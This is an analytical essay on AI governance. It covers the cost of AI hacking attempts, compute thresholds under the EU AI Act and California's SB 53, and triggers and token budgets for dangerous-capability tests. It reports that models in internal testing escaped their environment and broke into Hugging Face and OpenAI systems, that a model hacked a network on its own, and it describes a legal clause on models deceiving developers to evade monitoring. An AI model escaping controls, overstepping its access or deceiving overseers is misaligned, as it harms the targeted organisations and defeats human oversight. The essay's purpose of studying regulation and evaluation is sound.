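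The weaker model was also much cheaper on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, an attacker could buy 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, but they would be of little use if every attempt failed at the same step.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, so a success takes up to 40 million tokens at the small budget and up to 167 million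 at the large one. Many short attempts would then use fewer tokens per success, provided the 5% comes from chance on each attempt and not from a few easy tasks. A tester trying to find the most a model can do would therefore choose a different budget from an attacker who wants the lowest cost per success.

Even the hardest tests are inexpensive to run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article on the Zero Energy test, reports that the fastest successful break-in took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute. An error in the set-up gave the model a head start, and nobody was defending the network. The $50 also excludes the cost of getting around the safeguards on the public version of the model.

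Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of benchmarks was falling at a median rate of 73-fold a year. A weighted average gave 32,000-fold, but this dropped to 27-fold when one extreme case was removed. At 27-fold a year, a result that costs $50 today would cost less than $2 in a year. The rate for hacking could be quite different, but if only a well-funded group can afford a capability now, others may be able to afford it soon.

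Price also has weaknesses as an axis. Companies set prices for commercial reasons and can change them at any time. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware, or uses a stolen account, does not pay the advertised rate. Compute may also be a small part of an attack's total cost. Someone attempting a biological attack would probably spend far more on equipment, materials and practice than on tokens, so cheaper tokens would add little to the danger unless the model's advice also got better.

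## Which measure should decide which models a law covers?

Lawmakers who want to cover the most dangerous models have mostly chosen training compute as the measure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. These rules therefore treat a model the same whether it uses a thousand tokens on a task or a hundred million.

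### The thresholds in force

The EU has the lowest threshold. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the developer must, according to Heim and Koessler, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

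The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These are the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on benchmarks and other tests, and its reach. For reach, the annex gives a figure of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Most of the other criteria have no number or weight, so the Commission has a good deal of discretion. Pretraining loss and inference compute are not on the list.

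California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), all developers above that threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

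New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

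The United States also briefly had a federal threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights (the trained parameters) and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23. A threshold a thousand times lower makes sense if a specialised model can help design a pathogen at a scale where a chatbot is still harmless. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a separate threshold for biology.

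### The argument for training compute

Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates track risk better than compute does. But a government first has to decide which developers to look at, and for that it needs a measure that is available early, cheap to obtain and hard to fake. They think compute meets those requirements better than any other measure.

A rule that applies only to finished models may come too late, so SB 53 covers anyone who "intends to use" enough compute. But developers can't estimate their compute as reliably in advance now that they keep training models long after pretraining. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company could release a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, add 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning over the following months, and cross the law's threshold while the model is already in use.

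Compute is also easy to count, at least in principle. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, 5,000 chips would take about eleven weeks to reach 10^25 operations. In practice chips run well below full speed, so it would take longer.

Deciding which compute to count is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, SB 53 adds later training, and Recital 111 of the AI Act also adds the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 10^25 on having an older model write training text. The total is 8 × 10^25 FLOP under the first rule, 9.5 × 10^25 under the second and 1.05 × 10^26 under the third.

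| Method of counting | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only (Heim and Koessler) | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining and later training (SB 53) | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Both, plus synthetic data (AI Act) | 1.05 × 10^26 |

The model is below California's threshold under California's method of counting compute, but above it under the EU's. California's law, SB 53, does not mention synthetic data, and a court might read "the original training run" broadly enough to include it. The choice of method will matter more as reinforcement learning and synthetic data take up more of a developer's compute.

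Heim and Koessler value compute partly because outsiders can check it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model. Several researchers have proposed making cloud companies identify large customers, much as banks do. But when a developer owns its data centres, no supplier can check how it uses them. McCandlish's disclosure about Claude also suggests that outsiders can verify little today, since one careful estimate of a model's compute fell fourfold overnight in response.

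On this argument, evading the law should be self-defeating because a developer that uses less compute also gets a weaker model. That holds only if everything else stays the same. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get a frontier model without a frontier-sized training run: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of inference compute. SB 53 closes part of this gap by counting the compute from a developer's later training together with that of the original run. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so it probably doesn't cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's large open model.

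Finally, a compute threshold spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. If a modern chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a fixed threshold may need to be lowered or raised over time. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips bring smaller companies above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that the models it covers are fairly safe.

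### Is a rough first filter good enough?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known criticism of these thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Hooker also objected that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds, which is only to select models for a closer look, so that regulators can see the risks and companies spend enough on understanding them. If a rule imposes precautions based on compute alone, they want the developer to be able to drop those precautions once tests show they are unnecessary.

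This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, but not for dangerous models below it, because those are never examined more closely. A filter can therefore correlate strongly with risk overall and still be a bad one if it misses some of the most dangerous models.

Under the EU's law, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. Its legislative findings say that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, but leave that problem to future legislation. In both the EU and California, a regulator still has to learn that such a model exists before anyone can act on it.

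### Inference scaling and a two-tier threshold

Inference compute makes these misses more likely. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb for how far a user can make up for a smaller training run, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = pretraining orders + 0.7 × inference orders

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute has an effective training compute of 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. It would perform roughly like a model well above California's threshold, even though its actual training compute is only a tenth of the EU's threshold. Someone who needed that performance for only a few important tasks might well be able to afford the extra inference.

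Ord points out that many methods of using extra inference compute reach a plateau, and that a model as old as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. GLM-5.2, a newer model, also stalled on the simulated company network. But the amount of compute that models can use before they plateau has been rising. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The rule of thumb is therefore more useful as a warning that thresholds can miss capable systems than as a formula for calculating a particular system's capability.

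Ord sees a basic difficulty with the obvious fix, which is to add inference compute to the total. Existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, but a threshold that included inference would regulate dangerous uses of them. The same weights could be legal to run for a minute and heavily regulated after a week. The developer could not tell at release whether its model would cross the threshold, and for an open model it might never find out.

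Ord's alternative is a two-tier threshold. It would cover models pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference compute. Coverage would still depend on the model itself. Ord considers this rule more complicated than the current thresholds and less clear in borderline cases.

The lower tier would also cover far more models now than it would have when Ord proposed it. Long reasoning was a new technique then, but most leading models now use it, so the tier would amount to a general threshold of 10^24 FLOP for new models. At the chip prices assumed above, a training run of that size costs about $1.4 million. A regulator could narrow the tier by requiring a minimum gain in score for each tenfold increase in tokens, but measuring that gain requires the expensive capability testing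 that the filter is meant to postpone.

Developers can also use inference compute to train models, and Ord thinks that repeated rounds of distillation from models with large inference budgets could make capabilities grow very quickly. A compute count can capture some of this compute if it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU's does. SB 53's wording is less clear, which is a reason for California to copy the EU's method even if it keeps a different threshold.

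Two papers on inference governance consider more than training compute. *The Inference Gap* describes the same loophole, a training run below the threshold combined with heavy inference, and proposes capability evaluations that take the inference budget into account. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms that regulators could use to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. But none is adequate against a state-level operator determined to get around it, and the ratings apply to large commercial services, not to people running open models on their own computers. Ansari would keep training compute as a preliminary screen, calling it necessary but not sufficient.

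### How the Hugging Face incident escaped the law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

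No disclosure rule in California's SB 53 applied to the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state said the hack had not met the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI itself revealed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

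McCandlish has used the incident as an argument against relying on 10^26 FLOP alone. But the wording of SB 53 suggests that compute was not the main obstacle. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
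- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A break-in that exposes a company's data can be serious and still fall far below these levels. The deception clause is the most plausible fit, but two of its conditions are open to argument. If the models were also below 10^26 FLOP, that would have been a second reason for the law not to apply. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP without changing the definition of an incident would probably have made no difference.

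OpenAI's proposed amendments are consistent with this reading. According to Constantin, the company wants SB 53 to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Neither amendment would change the compute threshold. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

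Newsom's administration published its own recommendations on 18 November 2026, after consulting four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Testing during development could have applied to OpenAI's models before they escaped. A baseline for every AI company would not need a compute threshold, but the state would still have to decide which models are powerful enough for the heavier duties.

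In a separate review of the threshold, the California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions. The legislature would have to make any change. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out what the review must consider, including comparable thresholds elsewhere, how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it.

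Those criteria are close to Heim and Koessler's reasons for choosing compute, so they support keeping it in some form, but not keeping the threshold at 10^26. The review is meant to ensure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier, and according to Anthropic, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less compute than that.

### Should the line be 10^25?

Anthropic wants to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this could impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers. Larger companies could absorb those costs more easily, giving them a competitive advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the proposed threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models,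 so rules meant for the most advanced systems could also cover much less capable ones.

Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the second part of that argument. The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. So even if a threshold is far below the compute used in the largest training runs, it may not be far below the compute used to train the most capable models.

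Whether Sacks's point about small companies holds depends on the rest of the law. A developer working alone is unlikely to spend $14 million on chips for one training run, but a well-funded startup might. If California kept its revenue test, a startup below $500 million would only have to make the basic disclosures and report incidents. If Congress passed a version without such a test, the same startup could face the same paperwork as Google. Companies that offer large models in Europe already face a 10^25 threshold, so the extra burden on them would be smaller.

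The burden on small companies would grow over time, as Heim and Koessler predict, because the price of 10^25 FLOP keeps falling. DeepSeek V4-Pro is already close to that threshold. Its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate, so post-training that used just over 3% as much compute would put it above the threshold. In AISI's tests, it was much weaker at hacking than the leading closed models, which supports Sacks's concern about covering less capable systems. But a regulator that wants warning of dangerous open models might want the law to cover it.

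Lowering the threshold tenfold would also be only a temporary fix. The estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier imply that the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold every 7 to 44 months. If the faster estimates are right, a model as capable as one trained with just over 10^26 FLOP today could take less than 10^25 FLOP to train before the end of 2027. A legislature that writes any number into law therefore needs a quick way to revise it. The EU has one, because the Commission can amend its threshold, but California does not yet have one.

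### Capability tests and pretraining loss

A law could cover models according to what they can do. This would solve the problem of efficient models, since a model that can break into a corporate network would be covered whatever its training cost. Heim and Koessler reject capability as a first filter because nobody can run the tests until the model exists, and good tests are expensive. The approach is also circular, because a developer the law doesn't yet cover has no duty to run the tests that would show it should be covered.

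A government can avoid this circularity by testing models itself, as AISI and CAISI do. That works best for closed models, because a company can still restrict them after a bad result. A law based on test scores would also have to specify a token budget for the tests, and probably raise it regularly.

A capability index would be cheaper than a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring frontier models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, including some private benchmarks so that companies cannot easily train for the test. Such an index would work well as a second filter for models above a low compute threshold. It would be of little use for assessing a model built for one dangerous purpose, because it gives most weight to general ability.

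Heim and Koessler also propose combining compute with other measures. Adding capability tests would catch the most capable models, and adding the number of users would catch the most widely used. The number of users has the same defect as a test, since it is unknown before release. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider both capability tests and user numbers for models below the 10^25 threshold.

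Pretraining loss is a poor measure for deciding which models a law covers. Besides the problems that Kaplan and others raised, a small developer cannot confidently predict its model's loss before training, and companies are supposed to learn early whether they are covered.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Some proposals avoid these problems by covering developers rather than models. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. A proposed California ballot initiative, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies" that do substantial research in the state and are above a certain scale.

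Spending is easy to audit because companies already keep accounts. Michigan's $5 million threshold would buy about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the prices assumed above, so it would cover models trained with less compute than either existing compute threshold requires. The $100 million condition exempts most small companies. A company's total spending also includes the experiments behind an efficient model, which the compute count for its final run leaves out.

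Revenue, the measure in SB 53, is a worse guide to a developer's resources than spending. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet has almost no revenue. If it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risk. If the law measured spending instead, the laboratory would count as a large developer.

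The Reason Foundation warns that if five or ten more states write their own definitions of the frontier, companies will struggle to comply with all of them. It suggests that states keep their definitions aligned with national and international standards. This is a reason to agree on one measure, but it doesn't help decide which one.

A more ambitious approach counts all of a company's compute and records what it is for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company would log every job on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip, and details such as the model and data involved. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

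In one of their examples, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle. Safety-related classifiers and other research take 4% each, and the remaining 2% serves customers while also producing data that the company trains on. If the company had 100,000 chips of the kind assumed above, the 64% and 2% that contribute to new capabilities would together come to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP a year. The company could do all of that work, and build a leading model, without any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

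Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a deliberate slowdown in AI development. Lifland and colleagues suggest the kind of rule it could support, such as requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for anything else, including unpublished work on new capabilities. Such a rule gives companies a strong reason to label capabilities research as something else or move it to unreported chips. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their audit could not withstand that pressure, but stricter measures could limit the error to about 6%.

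A coverage threshold would need much less detail, because a regulator would only have to know whether a company's research compute was above some large number. For a leading developer, an error of 6% would rarely change the answer. This makes company-wide compute more promising for deciding who is covered than for controlling how fast a company moves. Companies would still have to keep a new kind of record, whereas spending is already in their accounts.

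### Four test cases

The table shows which of four hypothetical models each rule would cover. Model A is at the frontier, and its training took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, much of it reinforcement learning. Model B was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP but had very little post-training, and it is less capable than A. Model C is a small reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and its user runs it for 10,000 times the usual number of tokens on a task. Model D was trained on DNA and protein sequences with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and can only design biological molecules. Large companies built A and B, while companies that spend less than $100 million a year built C and D.

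| Rule | A: efficient frontier model | B: large, little post-training | C: small, heavy inference | D: biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (10^25) | Yes | Yes | Only if designated | No |
| SB 53 (10^26) | No | Yes | No | No |
| US order of 2023 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ord's two tiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability tests | Yes | If it scores high enough | If the test allows enough tokens | If the test suits biology models |
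| Pretraining loss | Depends on the threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Developer spending | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company-wide research compute | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Model B is the easiest case. Every rule except capability tests would certainly cover it. That may be unnecessary, but it would only mean some extra testing by a company that can afford it. Coverage may also be warranted, since another round of post-training could make B much more capable.

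Model A is the one that current American law misclassifies. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fix this for now, but a company-based rule would keep working as training became more efficient. Such a rule would also cover models still in testing, if its duties applied to everything the company builds. SB 53 does not meet that condition, because even a large frontier developer owes most of its duties only for models above 10^26 FLOP.

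Model D falls outside both laws for a different reason. The AI Act's rule applies to general-purpose models, and SB 53 applies to models trained on broad data and designed for generality of output. D fits neither description, so lowering the compute threshold would not make either law cover it. It needs its own definition and threshold, as in the 2023 order, or controls elsewhere, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

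A spending threshold for companies and a separate threshold for biology models would therefore cover A, B and D. This combination seems better than any single FLOP threshold. A low compute threshold could also identify new developers before their spending reached $100 million.

Model C remains the hardest to cover. Ord's lower tier includes it, but only by also including many harmless models of the same size. If the user reaches C through a commercial service, the company running the service can see that one customer is using 10,000 times the normal number of tokens, and the law could require it to ask why. If C is an open model running on the user's own chips, nobody else can see this usage. A designation power like the European Commission's would let a regulator act once someone had shown what C can do with a large budget, but by then anyone who wanted the model could already have a copy.

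## Which measure should trigger new dangerous-capability tests?

A developer covered by a law still needs to know when its last safety tests have gone out of date. The coverage threshold can be crude because evaluations follow it and correct its mistakes, as Heim and Koessler intend. But if the trigger for new evaluations fails to fire, nothing corrects that mistake, and the developer keeps relying on results for a weaker model.

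A trigger also has to start testing before a model becomes dangerous, so that the developer has time to prepare safeguards. The trigger must reflect changes made after the main training run, such as more reinforcement learning, new tools or cheaper tokens. A coverage threshold doesn't need to reflect these changes once the developer is above it.

### From fixed multiples to judgement

The first company frameworks set numerical triggers for testing. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to test at every twofold increase during a training run, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three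 months of fine-tuning. The time limits were meant to catch improvements that did not come from a larger training run.

Anthropic soon had trouble meeting its own rules. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The policy also mentioned a safety buffer, meaning that a model that passed should be able to grow sixfold in effective compute before it became dangerous. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and said it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

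A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, conceded that the tests had significantly understated the models' abilities, but thought the models were too far from the danger thresholds for this to matter. The post criticised the new procedure, in which Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, and run the full tests if either was true. It favoured a firm six-month deadline. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had these two steps, a preliminary assessment followed by a comprehensive one.

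The current documents leave more to the companies' judgement. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These deadlines are for publishing, not testing, although each Risk Report must include test results. The policy's rules on timing do not define "significantly" by a multiple of compute or anything else.

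Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to a true evaluation trigger. Google runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. After each later post-training run, it checks for "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. If the change could undermine the earlier case that the risks were acceptable, Google repeats the full assessment before release. It compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small upgrades eventually triggers another, even if no single upgrade would.

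OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company stopped using compute multiples to trigger tests because models were improving more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now requires a set of "scalable" tests, which the company can repeat using few resources, before it deploys a model.

A trigger tied to deployment can come too late, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in internal access to another model, trained for long-running tasks, after it failed in ways pre-deployment tests had not caught. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a third unreleased model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its *Pacing model development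 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. By late September, OpenAI wanted a much earlier trigger. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

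The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lets each company choose trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life. The company can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools a model can use, but must justify its choice. For its most capable models, the company must also update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code lists a broader range of measures than any of the early company rules, but doesn't set values for the trigger points.

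### How much can change between tests?

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a trigger set at a multiple m fires every

12 × ln m / ln g months

With tenfold growth a year, Anthropic's old fourfold trigger fires about every seven months, OpenAI's twofold trigger about every three and a half months, and Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger about every nine months. A footnote in Anthropic's April 2026 policy illustrates normal progress with compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripling every year. Together, these produce ninefold annual growth, so the fourfold trigger fires every seven and a half months.

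Whether a new test is due depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If its algorithms become 2.2 times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Six months after a full test, it has risen only 3.2-fold, so no new test is due. But if efficiency improves 16-fold a year, which is MIRI's lower estimate for models catching up with the frontier, effective compute rises 8.5-fold in six months, and a new test is due in less than four. A developer that wanted to avoid testing could defend the 2.2-fold estimate.

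The table compares four triggers at two speeds of progress. At the normal speed, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, as it has since September 2024, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. At the doubled speed, the index rises by 28 points a year and effective compute grows a hundredfold a year. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year at both speeds.

| Trigger | Months between tests (normal) | Index points gained (normal) | Months between tests (doubled) | Index points gained (doubled) |
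|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 4× training compute | 11.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 25.8 |
| 4× effective compute | 7.2 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 index points | 4.3 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

If tests are triggered by a fixed date or a multiple of training compute, the gain between tests doubles when progress is fastest. Something like this may already have happened at Anthropic. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found a roughly twofold speed-up there and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. A trigger based on a multiple of effective compute would adjust to such a change only if the developer measured its efficiency gains promptly and reported them honestly. A trigger based on a rise in an index would adjust without those measurements.

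A trigger based on pretraining loss would give the most uneven schedule. On METR's fit to OpenAI's figures, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Testing after every fall of 0.02 would have meant a test about every 11 months in the earlier period, when reasoning models arrived, and about every seven weeks in the later one. If the index rose by 14 points a year throughout, OpenAI's models would have gained almost 13 points between tests at first and less than 2 later.

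Loss may be more useful while a model is still in training. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, suggests measuring it on scientific or technical text, which gives a continuous signal before ordinary benchmarks work. A sudden improvement in predicting virology papers would be a good reason to run the biology tests sooner.

Whatever the trigger, the safety buffer has to cover both the interval between tests and the time needed to run them and act on the results. Anthropic's old policy allowed a fourfold increase in effective compute between tests and had a sixfold buffer, which left a factor of 1.5 for testing and responding. That is about two months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about one month if it grows a hundredfold. For comparison, OpenAI took 25 days from its first warning about Astra to its announcement in *Path to Astra*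 that the model had reached the Critical level.

### Changes that triggers miss

A developer can upgrade a model with reinforcement learning, someone can build a better agent framework (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work), or the model's price can fall. The last two leave the model itself unchanged.

| Trigger | Reinforcement-learning upgrade | New agent framework | Price cut |
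|---|---|---|---|
| 4× training compute | Misses it unless the run is huge | Misses it | Misses it |
| 4× effective compute | Fires if the estimate includes a large enough post-training gain | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fall in pretraining loss | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rise in a capability index | Fires if the gain is large enough | Fires only if someone retests with the framework | Misses it |
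| Every six months | Fires late | Fires late, and helps only if testers use the framework | Fires late, and helps only if testers raise the token budget |
| Check after each post-training run | Fires | Misses it | Misses it |

DeepSeek-R1, released a month after DeepSeek-V3, is a real example of a reinforcement-learning upgrade. Its 6.6-point gain on the index would have set off a 5-point trigger, and a check after post-training would also have led to new tests. A loss trigger could not have, because both models share the same pretrained base. A rule requiring tests every six months might have left R1 untested for another five months.

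An index can also miss a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that learns to operate a computer or reason at length but does worse on traditional benchmarks. It recommends asking experts whether the new ability changes the risk, even if the general score falls.

New agent frameworks are harder to handle because outsiders often build them. A developer can retest when it releases its own tools, but it may learn of an attacker's framework only after someone has used it. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring models after release and forecasting how far outsiders could extend them. They also point to continual learning, in which a model's parameters would keep changing while people use it. Such a model might improve without a new release or separate post-training run, so a trigger tied to either event would miss the improvement.

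A price cut can raise the risk from an unchanged model. In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, which implies a gain of about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold, an attacker gets that gain for the same money. Hardware improvements also raise the risk. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a user with a constant share of the capacity would gain about 12 points a year in AISI's example, without a new model.

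No single trigger covers all these cases. A rise of about 5 index points since the last full test seems the best main trigger, because it limits how much capability can grow untested. A developer would also need a quick check after every post-training run and every major new tool, and a six-month limit between tests to catch changes the other rules miss. To account for price cuts, the developer could reassess the model whenever a fixed sum buys ten times as many tokens as at the last test. This reassessment might not require new runs if the earlier test covered a wide enough range of budgets.

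### Choosing a token budget

A developer that tests at the right moment can still get a misleading result if it gives the model too few tokens. In its critical capability assessments, Google tries to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" for the threat in question. OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". Both principles are sound, but neither company's description of its tests states how many tokens the model gets.

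One way to set a test's token budget is to start from how much money an attacker could spend. At the mid-2026 price of Claude Opus 4.6, $85 for 100 million tokens, a criminal group with $1,000 for each attempt could buy about 1.2 billion tokens. The budget also has to allow for falling prices, so that the result stays valid until the next test. If that test is six months away and tokens per dollar increase 4.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for capacity, $1,000 will buy about 2.5 billion tokens by then. The relevant budget is therefore about 25 times the 100 million tokens that AISI used on "The Last Ones". A government attacker could afford far more, so a developer worried about both would need two budgets.

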